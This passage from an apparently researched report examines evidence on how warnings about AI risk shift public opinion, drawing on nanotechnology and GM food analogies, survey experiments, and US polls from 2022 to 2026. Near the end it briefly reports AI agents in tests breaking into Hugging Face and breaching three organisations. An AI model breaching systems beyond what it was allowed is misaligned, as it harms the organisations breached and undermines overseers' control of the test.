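| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

Balanced information about nanotechnology did not change average opinion, because people with different values moved in opposite directions. The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), presents this as strong evidence that values will shape public attitudes to the technology.

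The movements were small, however. Egalitarian communitarians were 0.08 points more favourable than hierarchical individualists without the extra information and 0.24 points less favourable with it, a swing of 0.32 points on a scale with a range of 3. Both groups still thought on average that the benefits outweighed the risks. Kahan (2010) later wrote in *Fixing the Communications Failures* that people given the information "immediately splintered into highly polarized factions", which is far too strong a description of these averages. People with more extreme values may have moved further apart than the averages show.

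The statistical evidence is also weaker than it sounds. The 350 informed participants fell into four combinations of values, so each group averaged fewer than 90 people. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to declare a difference significant if it is in the predicted direction.

*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) summarises two further experiments, which varied the messenger and the example. When fictional experts delivered the arguments, participants tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whatever position that expert took. But when each side of the debate included experts with different values, the views of participants with different values moved closer together.

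The choice of example could also backfire. Descriptions of nanotechnology as a way to remove arsenic from groundwater, or to protect against biological weapons, made people think nanotechnology was riskier. The researchers suggest that people's anxiety about these dangers spread to the technology meant to address them.

If a campaign about an unfamiliar AI risk makes half its audience more concerned and the other half more dismissive, a survey of the average will find no effect, even though the campaign has made broad political agreement harder to reach. Evaluators should therefore report results separately by values and party, which requires a much larger sample. The messenger experiment suggests recruiting spokespeople with varied politics from the start, particularly if the parties begin to divide over AI. Kahan and colleagues tested balanced information, whereas campaign warnings are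 usually one-sided, so the effects may differ in size.

GM food has been controversial in the United States for years without dividing Americans by politics, as the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's own research group, has repeatedly pointed out. The laboratory result therefore describes a tendency that may or may not emerge, depending on events.

### Why nanotechnology caused no similar alarm

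Nanotechnology shared many features with GM food that could have led to a similar dispute. In 2003 the ETC Group, which had also campaigned against GM crops, called for a moratorium on making nanomaterials, and the Prince of Wales raised concerns. There was also an extinction scenario, "grey goo", in which self-copying machines consume everything on Earth. In 2006 about 100 people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. Investigators found that the spray contained no nanoparticles, but Pusztai's study of GM potatoes had caused a national row in Britain on evidence that was no better.

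Experts had not reassured the public either. In a survey described by Big Think, scientists were more worried than ordinary people about nanotechnology's effects on health and the environment. Press coverage may have helped to keep people calm. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the media tend to stress the benefits of new technologies, including nanotechnology, over the risks.

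The most important difference may be that people eat GM food, and that it was put in their meals without their consent just after another food had proved deadly. They encountered nanotechnology in sunscreen, tennis rackets and stain-resistant trousers, which have too little in common to seem like one thing to support or oppose. Businesses also stood to make money from opposition to GM food, but little from opposition to nanotechnology. Organic farmers could sell an alternative to GM food, newspapers could sell copies and supermarkets could advertise that they were GM-free.

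Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. AI resembles GM food in that companies are adding it to products whose users did not ask for it. But a food company could replace GM soya with ordinary soya and carry on as before, whereas a software company that gives up AI may lose its customers to a competitor that keeps it.

### Was the GM campaign a success for the public?

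The campaigners got much of what they asked for. Their defenders say the public did too, since most Europeans wanted labels and a choice and now have both. They do not think the safety record settles whether the campaign was justified. Durant and Lindsey point out that the dispute was also about farming, the environment and the power of large companies, and a person can object to Monsanto's influence over seeds while accepting that its soya is safe to eat.

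Critics judge the campaign by the scientific evidence. Biofortified (2009), a blog about plant genetics, quotes a *Seed* magazine article that contrasts Europe's acceptance of the scientific consensus on global warming with its rejection of GM crops. Later evidence on safety has mostly supported the critics. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that GM foods were less safe than conventional ones. The review also found no sign that GM crops had made American yields grow faster, so European shoppers may have lost little by going without them.

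Other people may have given up more. In 2004 the biotechnology company Monsanto dropped its GM wheat after many American and Canadian farmers feared that they could not sell it in Europe or Japan, according to RAND's *Perceptions of Food That Are an Ocean Apart* (2004). Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a severe shortage in 2002, citing fears for health and, in part, for its exports to Europe. Whether the campaign served the public therefore depends on whether "the public" includes Zambians, and on how much poor farmers would have gained from crops that companies might have developed if GM food had been more widely accepted.

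The campaign did not end Europe's use of GM crops either. European farmers still feed imported GM soya to their animals, and shops can sell the meat, milk and eggs without a GM label.

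## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Since at least 2016, researchers have shown different warnings about AI to different people and compared their answers, mostly in online surveys that last a few minutes. Concern rose slightly in studies with a control group and usually rose more in studies without one. The studies without a control group also tended to use longer material, so the missing control group may explain only part of the difference.

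### Headlines about catastrophe

The best evidence comes from three online experiments that the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments included 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

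Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw five headlines about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the tone similar across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

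Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the extinction headlines raised the rating for existential risks by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. In June participants also answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The rating rose by 0.31 points, about 3% of that scale's range, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

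The headlines probably did raise concern about existential risk, since the five-point result appeared in two separate samples. But the control group read nothing, so part of the rise could come from spending a minute thinking about AI. Participants could also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Hoes and Gilardi did not survey anyone again later, so the effect could have disappeared by the next day. On the other hand, reading five headlines is closer to glancing at a news website than to seeing a campaign.

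### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

When warnings about extinction from AI became prominent in 2023, some researchers objected that the warnings would distract from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how societies assess risk, discusses a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics added that talk of future catastrophe suits technology companies because it draws attention away from what their products do now.

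Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this objection. The table shows how people who read the extinction headlines rated present harms, compared with people who read nothing.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years | 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
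| They would have a significant impact | 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the February result, a rise, is statistically significant after the correction. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly misses significance. The fall did not recur in the June experiment, which had a larger sample.

People probably think about present harms and existential risks separately, which would help explain why concern about present harms did not fall. Participants' ratings of the two formed distinct clusters, and a headline about extinction gives readers no reason to think that biased software or job losses are less likely. Participants in every group also thought present harms more likely than existential ones. In a University of Zurich press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public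 debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

However, these ratings are only a partial test of the objection. The critics mostly worried that the two kinds of risk would compete for limited resources, such as a legislative committee's hearings or a foundation's budget. Participants faced no such limit, since they could rate both kinds of risk 9 out of 10.

Events in 2023 provide some evidence against the strongest version of the objection, which holds that extinction warnings push AI's present harms off the agenda. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. The Ford Foundation, a large funder of work on present harms, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after giving it $570,000 over five years in 2021. But nobody knows how much attention and money these harms would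 have attracted without the warnings.

### Long essays and a survey one month later

The oldest experiment on AI risk messages is the only one with a delayed follow-up. In 2016 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recruited 3,627 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that he assigned each reader one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that advanced AI could be dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. Alexander removed the writers' names from the essays, and 70% of participants said they finished theirs.

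Concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10, about 6% of the scale's range. Readers of the AI essays were significantly more concerned afterwards than readers of the placebo, but the four essays' effects did not differ significantly. People also became slightly more likely to expect a superintelligent AI to turn hostile (from 6.4 to 6.8) and to defeat humanity if it did (from 6.8 to 7.1).

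A month later 2,347 people answered again, and about two-thirds of the effect remained. In the hypothetical campaign above, losing the other third would raise the cost per person persuaded from $20 to $30. The effects of the essays, like those of the newspaper opinion articles, faded much less than those of the Texas television advertisements.

The sample is the main weakness. The participants had chosen to read a blog that often discussed AI risk, and 60% already knew the subject fairly well. They also liked the blogger, Alexander, who had written one of the four essays. A commenter asked whether the result would hold if "someone less beloved" ran the experiment. Alexander had tried to limit demand effects by giving only half of the participants a survey before the essay, so that the rest had no earlier answer to raise. The two halves gave similar results. But as the commenter pointed out,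 people may still agree out of politeness with someone who is trying to persuade them.

More than a third of participants did not return for the second survey. If those who disliked their essay were less willing to come back, the two-thirds figure overstates how much of the effect lasted.

### Short arguments and their rebuttals

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested much shorter arguments on the general public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) reports four polls with about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a new estimate.

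In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, and estimates averaged 24% overall. Some of the changes were probably noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, presumably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

The researchers included a control argument. They introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was third from last at raising their estimates of the risk. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* on LessWrong objected that it is a good argument about music, so people were right to find it compelling. Either way, people can find a message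 compelling without coming to think that AI is more dangerous.

The argument that experts are worried did worst at raising participants' estimates of the risk, although campaigners use it very often. It cited experts who put the chance of human extinction at, for example, 5%. Many participants had started with a higher estimate, and commenters suggested that the experts' figure led them to lower it. The ranking is not reliable because each argument had fewer than 50 participants, but the commenters' explanation is plausible and easy to test.

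In a first AI Impacts poll of 40 people, each argument appeared with counterarguments underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, the average estimate rose. This is weak evidence about the effect of rebuttals, because the researchers did not randomise the change and the first poll was very small. Still, opponents will respond to a real campaign, and most tests of AI messages leave out their responses.

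### Larger rises without a control group

Several researchers have asked people about AI, shown them a warning and asked again in the same session. Outside news has little time to affect the second answer, but it can still differ from the first because people say what they think the researchers want to hear, because their answers vary randomly, or because they were asked to think about the subject twice.

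Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used the design as a side test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as writing that a model "thinks", changes people's views. They gave 718 Americans articles in either humanlike or plainer language and found little or no immediate difference between the groups.

Hou and colleagues gave another group a "Doomsday" packet to check that one reading session could change views at all. The packet contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. After reading it, 97 people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The researchers calculated that the answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they had not.

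The same 97 readers did not clearly become more worried that humans would lose control of AI, but the group may have been too small to give a conclusive result. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers apparently stayed the same. The result on safety testing is less reliable than the result on society, because the questions asked after the reading differed from those asked before it. The Doomsday packet was assigned at random, so the 718 other readers could have served as a control group, but Hou and colleagues report only the change within the Doomsday group.

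In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to inform the public about threats to humanity, tested ten news articles and videos, each on 50 American or Dutch participants. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023 it tested seven more items, each on 50 Americans, and this time also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

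| Media item | Rise in average concern (points) | Rise in average extinction estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 1.5 | About 8 |
| CNN | 1.5 | 9 |
| CNBC | 1.3 | 9 |
| *Time*, article by Yudkowsky | 1.3 | 11 |
| *Time*, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | 1.3 | About 4 |
| Fox News, article | 0.9 | About 4 |
| Fox News, video | 0.7 | About 8 |

As a share of the scale, these rises in concern are two to five times as large as the 3% rise Hoes and Gilardi found on their ten-point scale. A whole article or video should raise concern more than five headlines would, and the questions differed, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the lack of a control group.

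The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better, since over 80% of participants expressed some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. That is possible, but the items also differed in length, speakers and content, and the groups were small. If individual changes in concern typically varied by about 2 points, which is a guess, chance alone could produce a gap about as large as the one between the best and worst items.

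The Observatory also measured the share of people who ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction, or newly mentioned it, after seeing an item. This share averaged 40% in the first round. The measure doesn't subtract those who ranked AI lower, so random changes in people's answers can only raise it. A commenter also noted that 74% of Prolific's participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

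### A public talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people heard Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speak about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then answered questions. Kestin and Soares could match surveys from before and after the event for 89 people, and they report those answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

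People estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but people were choosing between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so this was a rise of only one step. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

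The audience was unusual. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. People who attend a talk with that title are more interested in the danger than most people, and probably more open to the speaker's case. Half of the attendees are missing from the matched sample, and those who stayed to answer twice may have liked the event more. Soares, who had just argued for a high number, was also one of the two researchers who asked attendees for their estimates. Attendees answered anonymously, which reduces the pressure to agree but doesn't remove it.

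Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it. Campaigners could take this as a reason to seek out people who have never heard the argument. The blog experiment gives weaker support, since readers with only a little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, not clearly different from the 0.5-point rise among all readers.

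The weakest design asks people to judge how much their own views changed. Noah Wilson gave 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family, one of four short texts about AI risk and asked how it had affected their concern. He reports that 79% said they were more concerned and about 80% more supportive of federal regulation. Participants could compare their views only with their memory of a few minutes earlier, and the question encouraged them to say that the text had worked.

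### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

Campaigners often need to choose between messages, and they can do so without knowing how large any one effect is. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues had 1,063 Americans judge 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

The study used best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each person saw each message about three times. A message scores high if people often pick it as most compelling and seldom as least compelling, and zero if they pick it equally often as each. The method prevents people from calling every message compelling, as they tend to do on rating scales.

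Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with older people and Trump voters.

A ranking of this kind doesn't measure persuasion. Suppose everyone already agrees with a message about jobs, so it changes no minds, while a message about extinction convinces one reader in 20 and strikes the other 19 as absurd. The jobs message would rank far higher, even though only the extinction message persuaded anyone. In the AI Impacts polls, for example, people found the music argument compelling, but it did little to raise their estimates of the danger.

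The scores are also relative, so they rank the themes without showing whether any of the 18 messages work. Three messages are a small sample of what could be said on a theme, and a single one can change the result. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message about an AI therapist, and without it the theme would have scored about zero.

Trippenbach and colleagues can reply that they want to mobilise people more than to change their beliefs, and that linking AI to an existing worry can raise its salience without persuading anyone. That is a good defence of the method, but the survey recorded which sentences people chose, not whether they acted. The focus groups also suggest a problem, because participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

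### Extinction or everyday harms?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail. According to terror management theory, people avoid reminders of death and cling to their existing views when they encounter one. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly accelerating AI seem unrealistic. Finally, they engage more with information they can relate to themselves, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

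The ranking tested none of these explanations, and the one about death has problems. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about inequality. Trippenbach and colleagues also say that the AI subject that has engaged the public most is news stories about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The theory itself is in some doubt. *Many Labs 4*, published in 2022, reported an attempt by 21 laboratories to repeat one of the theory's classic experiments. It found no overall effect, although defenders of the theory dispute the analysis.

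The explanation based on personal experience is stronger, but *The Day After* seems to be a counterexample, because the film drew a huge audience in 1983 even though it showed a catastrophe nobody had experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about extinction could become more effective once people have seen serious accidents with AI.

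A simpler explanation is that people have other things to worry about. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why people rejected the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 31% of respondents disagreed, and by far the most common reason they gave was that other priorities mattered more. People can't report motives they are unaware of, so this doesn't rule out that they were avoiding thoughts of death. But their answers suggest that many weighed the warning against other problems.

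Supporters of talking about extinction also object that a public worried about children and jobs may get age limits for chatbots and money for retraining, neither of which does much to prevent a loss of human control. The history of nuclear power gives some support to this worry, since public fear closed power stations but did not get rid of the warheads. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI news site Transformer, reports that people in AI safety have long feared that everyday concerns could push existential risk out of legislation altogether.

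The article itself disagrees, arguing that anxiety about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance is connected to loss of control and may be what gets existential risk discussed. This is plausible for some policies, since a law that makes companies test their models and report accidents could address both present harms and existential risk. But the studies described so far don't show that worrying about jobs leads people to worry about extinction. The February experiment by Hoes and Gilardi found an effect in the other direction, with headlines about extinction slightly raising concern about present harms.

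Leading with jobs or children is sensible for campaigners who need broad support for a law that also addresses everyday harms. If they need people to believe that AI could cause extinction, they have to say so. The experiments suggest that doing this raises that belief a little without reducing concern about anything else.

### Does anyone act?

All the results so far concern opinions or choices between messages. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether participants would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article does not report the results. The pooled framing experiments on other subjects found almost no effect on political behaviour, so a rise in concern is not good evidence that people will take political action, such as writing a letter.

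Testing whether a warning about AI leads people to act would not be expensive. Suppose 2% of people sign a petition after reading an unrelated article, and 3% sign after reading the warning. Reliably detecting that difference takes about 3,800 people in each group, or 7,600 in total, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Wilson recruited participants online for a three-minute reading at about $1.57 each. At that price, the experiment would cost about $12,000, slightly over 1% of a $1 million advertising budget. Surveying the same people again a month later would cost more but would show how much of the effect on their opinions lasts.

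## AI in the news and public awareness of AI risk, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, Americans have heard about AI from news stories, politicians, colleagues and chatbots, and unlike in the experiments, researchers did not control who heard what. The share of Americans who think of AI as a possible cause of human extinction has grown, and so has the share who are uneasy about AI in general. The two increases happened mostly at different times, so they probably had different causes.

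### How many people name AI as a cause of extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a series of surveys that asked Americans to list, from most to least probable, three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The Observatory counts respondents as aware if their list includes AI, "robots" or "computers", but "technology" does not count. The share counted as aware rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

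The Observatory surveyed about 300 people through Prolific, the paid online panel that Hoes and Gilardi also used. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about 5 points either way for the latest figure and 3 for the earliest. The overall rise of 27 points is far too large to be chance, but the increases between surveys are less certain. The rise from 24% to 34% could have been anywhere from 3 to 17 points, and the rise from 12% to 15% may not have happened.

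The Observatory also suggests that awareness is now rising faster, though it acknowledges that it has few data points. If awareness had risen steadily from 15% in April 2024 to 34% in August 2026, it would have been about 29% in December 2025. The Observatory found 24% that month, with a margin of error just wide enough to include 29%, so the apparent acceleration could be noise.

Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty. Prolific's members volunteer for surveys and lean Democratic. The Observatory says that some participants didn't take every question seriously, and that it doesn't find the 34% very meaningful by itself. The trend is more trustworthy than any single figure, as long as the panel is unrepresentative in the same way each time. But the panel's bias may change, because researchers who study AI recruit heavily from such panels, and members may come across the subject more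 often every year.

The question also measures how people rank AI against other risks. Someone who worries about AI but thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are more probable counts as unaware, while someone who considers extinction nearly impossible can put AI third and count as aware. If fewer people listed a pandemic as COVID-19 receded, more could have listed AI instead. The Observatory offers its data on request, so a researcher could check how often people named the other causes.

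### General concern rose earlier

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 37% said it did in 2021 and 52% in June 2026. Nearly all of that rise happened in a few months. America's New Majority Project's *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise* cites Pew figures of 38% in December 2022 and 52% in 2023. Concern has stayed roughly level since then, while awareness has more than doubled.

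Adults under 30 are the exception. In 2021, 31% of them were more concerned than excited about AI, rising to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, compared with a rise from 64% to 71% among all adults.

Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. But by early 2026, AI was unpopular. Angelo (2026) reports an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one (*People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*). In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

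Answers about extinction itself depend on the wording. In March 2025, YouGov found that 37% of adults were concerned that AI could end the human race. In mid-2026, 27% of voters told another pollster that extinction from AI was likely, and in the October poll 33% of adults saw a "high risk" of it. Because the questions differed, these figures can't show whether belief in the danger rose or fell.

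### Many supporters of regulation, few votes

Large majorities of Americans favour regulating AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% of 2,000 adults supported robust regulation and 12% opposed it. The 73% may be high, because the Institute campaigns for such restrictions and described the key terms to participants before asking. But pollsters with no such stake get similar results. The Associated Press's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports an October 2026 poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

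It is still unclear what people want the rules to prevent. Otto, who wrote up the Observatory's December 2025 survey, says that people who are aware of the extinction risk often support strict measures such as a government-imposed pause. But he thinks majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction, rather than job losses, is still unlikely.

Many more people are concerned about AI than consider it a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it as one of their top two issues.

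The survey's figures imply that roughly one in 13 voters who expected AI to cause extinction also named AI as a top issue (about 2% of all voters), compared with about one in 18 other voters. Both ratios are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to make people only slightly more likely to treat AI as a political priority. This is a problem for campaigns that hope to make AI a higher priority by convincing more people of the danger.

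The share of people worried about AI is higher when a survey question lets them choose many worries. A month before congressional elections, Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that half of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. About as many (48%) were very concerned about people who can't find jobs, but more were very concerned about the price of food and consumer goods (73%) and the price of petrol and energy (74%).

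### A possible party divide

Until recently, Republicans and Democrats differed little in their concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. In 2023 the figure was 46% for Democrats, according to Mahoning Matters, a local news site, and 52% nationally, so Republicans must have been more concerned than Democrats that year. In October 2025, 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats rated AI's risk to society in the top two categories, according to *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026).

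By 2026, polls showed Democrats more worried about AI than Republicans. In the October poll by ABC, the *Post* and Ipsos, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In an Associated Press poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In an Annenberg survey reported by ScienceBlog, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little about AI.

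Nobody asked the same question before and after, so different wording could explain some of the gap. But a real divide would not be surprising, because President Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposes slowing its development, and voters often adopt a party leader's position on an unfamiliar subject. The divide is still moderate, since about half of Republicans share the Democrats' complaint about the speed of AI development.

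### Matching the changes with events

The table sets the Observatory's and Pew's figures beside some prominent events. A dash means that the organisation has no figure for that month.

| Date | Name AI as a cause of extinction (Observatory) | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Events since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 38% | Release of ChatGPT on 30 November |
| April 2023 | 12% | – | Open letter asking for a six-month pause |
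| August 2023 | – | 52% | One-sentence statement on extinction risk |
| April 2024 | 15% | – | AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain |
| June 2025 | – | About 50% | Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI |
| December 2025 | 24% | – | Lawsuit over a teenager's suicide; statement against superintelligence |
| June 2026 | – | 52% | Growing opposition to data centres |
| August 2026 | 34% | – | Break-ins by AI agents |

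Pew's 14-point jump came in the months after ChatGPT's release. In the same period, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May. No national survey was taken between the release and the letters, so it isn't possible to tell from Pew's figures how much of the jump any of them caused.

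The Observatory's series is a slightly better test of the extinction statement. Awareness rose by only 3 points between April 2023 and April 2024, a period that included the statement and its worldwide coverage. Given the margin of error, the true rise could be up to about 8 points, but the statement did not make it common for people to connect AI with extinction.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised another statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* shows how the organisers made it newsworthy. (The article discloses that the Institute donates to Transformer's publisher.) The signatories included former royals, conservative broadcasters, a former chairman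 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and five Nobel laureates, and the Institute released new polling on the same day. By collecting signatures and running a poll, the Institute got journalists to report both its demand and evidence that the public agreed.

Awareness was 24% two months later, up from 15% in April 2024. The statement may have contributed, but those 20 months also brought better chatbots, several lawsuits and the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Surveys in September and November 2025 would have narrowed down the cause.

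In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The Observatory suspects that this "rogue AI summer", the attention it got and faster progress in AI caused the rise to 34%. The survey's timing fits that explanation, but the previous survey was eight months earlier, and large advertising and film campaigns about AI also ran in between.

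Pew's latest figure on concern can't reflect any effect of the attack on Hugging Face, because Pew finished its interviews on 28 June, about two weeks before the attack. The October polls came after it, but they can't isolate its effect because they also followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September, which brought extinction warnings to a much wider audience. According to Fortune (2026), the claim that AI could cause human extinction had long been mostly outside what people in politics could safely say.

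### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues used Google search data to argue that warnings of extinction leave the public unmoved. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

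The best-known of those stories concerned Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT before he killed himself. His parents sued OpenAI that August. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, points out that ChatGPT was already several years old and very popular. The rise in searches therefore followed a particular story rather than the arrival of a new product.

The difference in searches after one family's tragedy and during years of warnings doesn't show that the warnings failed. Google reports searches relative to the busiest period on the chart, so a sharp peak makes everything before it look flat. People can also learn about an idea without searching for it. Awareness in the Observatory's surveys doubled between December 2022 and April 2024 while searches for "AI extinction" stayed low. And someone who reads that a product harmed a child has an obvious reason to look up the relevant law,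 whereas a warning about extinction prompts no particular search.

Trippenbach and colleagues published their analysis in November 2025. Repeating it with data from summer 2026 would show whether the break-ins, which resemble a loss of control more than the suicides do, had a similar effect on searches.

### Which risks the news covers

People may have learned to associate AI with extinction from news coverage, but only a small share of stories made that link. Allaham and colleagues analysed 16,312 English-language articles that reported harms from AI between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could mention several kinds of harm.

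| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Loss of control, human extinction | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

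Economic harms alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles, more than three times as many as existential risks. This fits the polls, in which far more people expect job losses than extinction, though people could form these expectations without reading the news.

The shares are approximate. GPT-4o sorted the articles, and in a hand-checked sample of 1,060 harms, it put about 15% in a clearly wrong category. The researchers could not read paywalled articles, which excludes much of the reporting by large newspapers. Counting articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as a brief item.

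Outlets on the right mentioned existential risks somewhat more often (9.1% of articles) than outlets on the left (6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found a related difference in how American outlets covered failures of AI systems. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with poor judgment or weak safeguards. That pattern matches the 2023 polls, when Republicans were more concerned, but not the October 2026 polls, when Democrats were more concerned.

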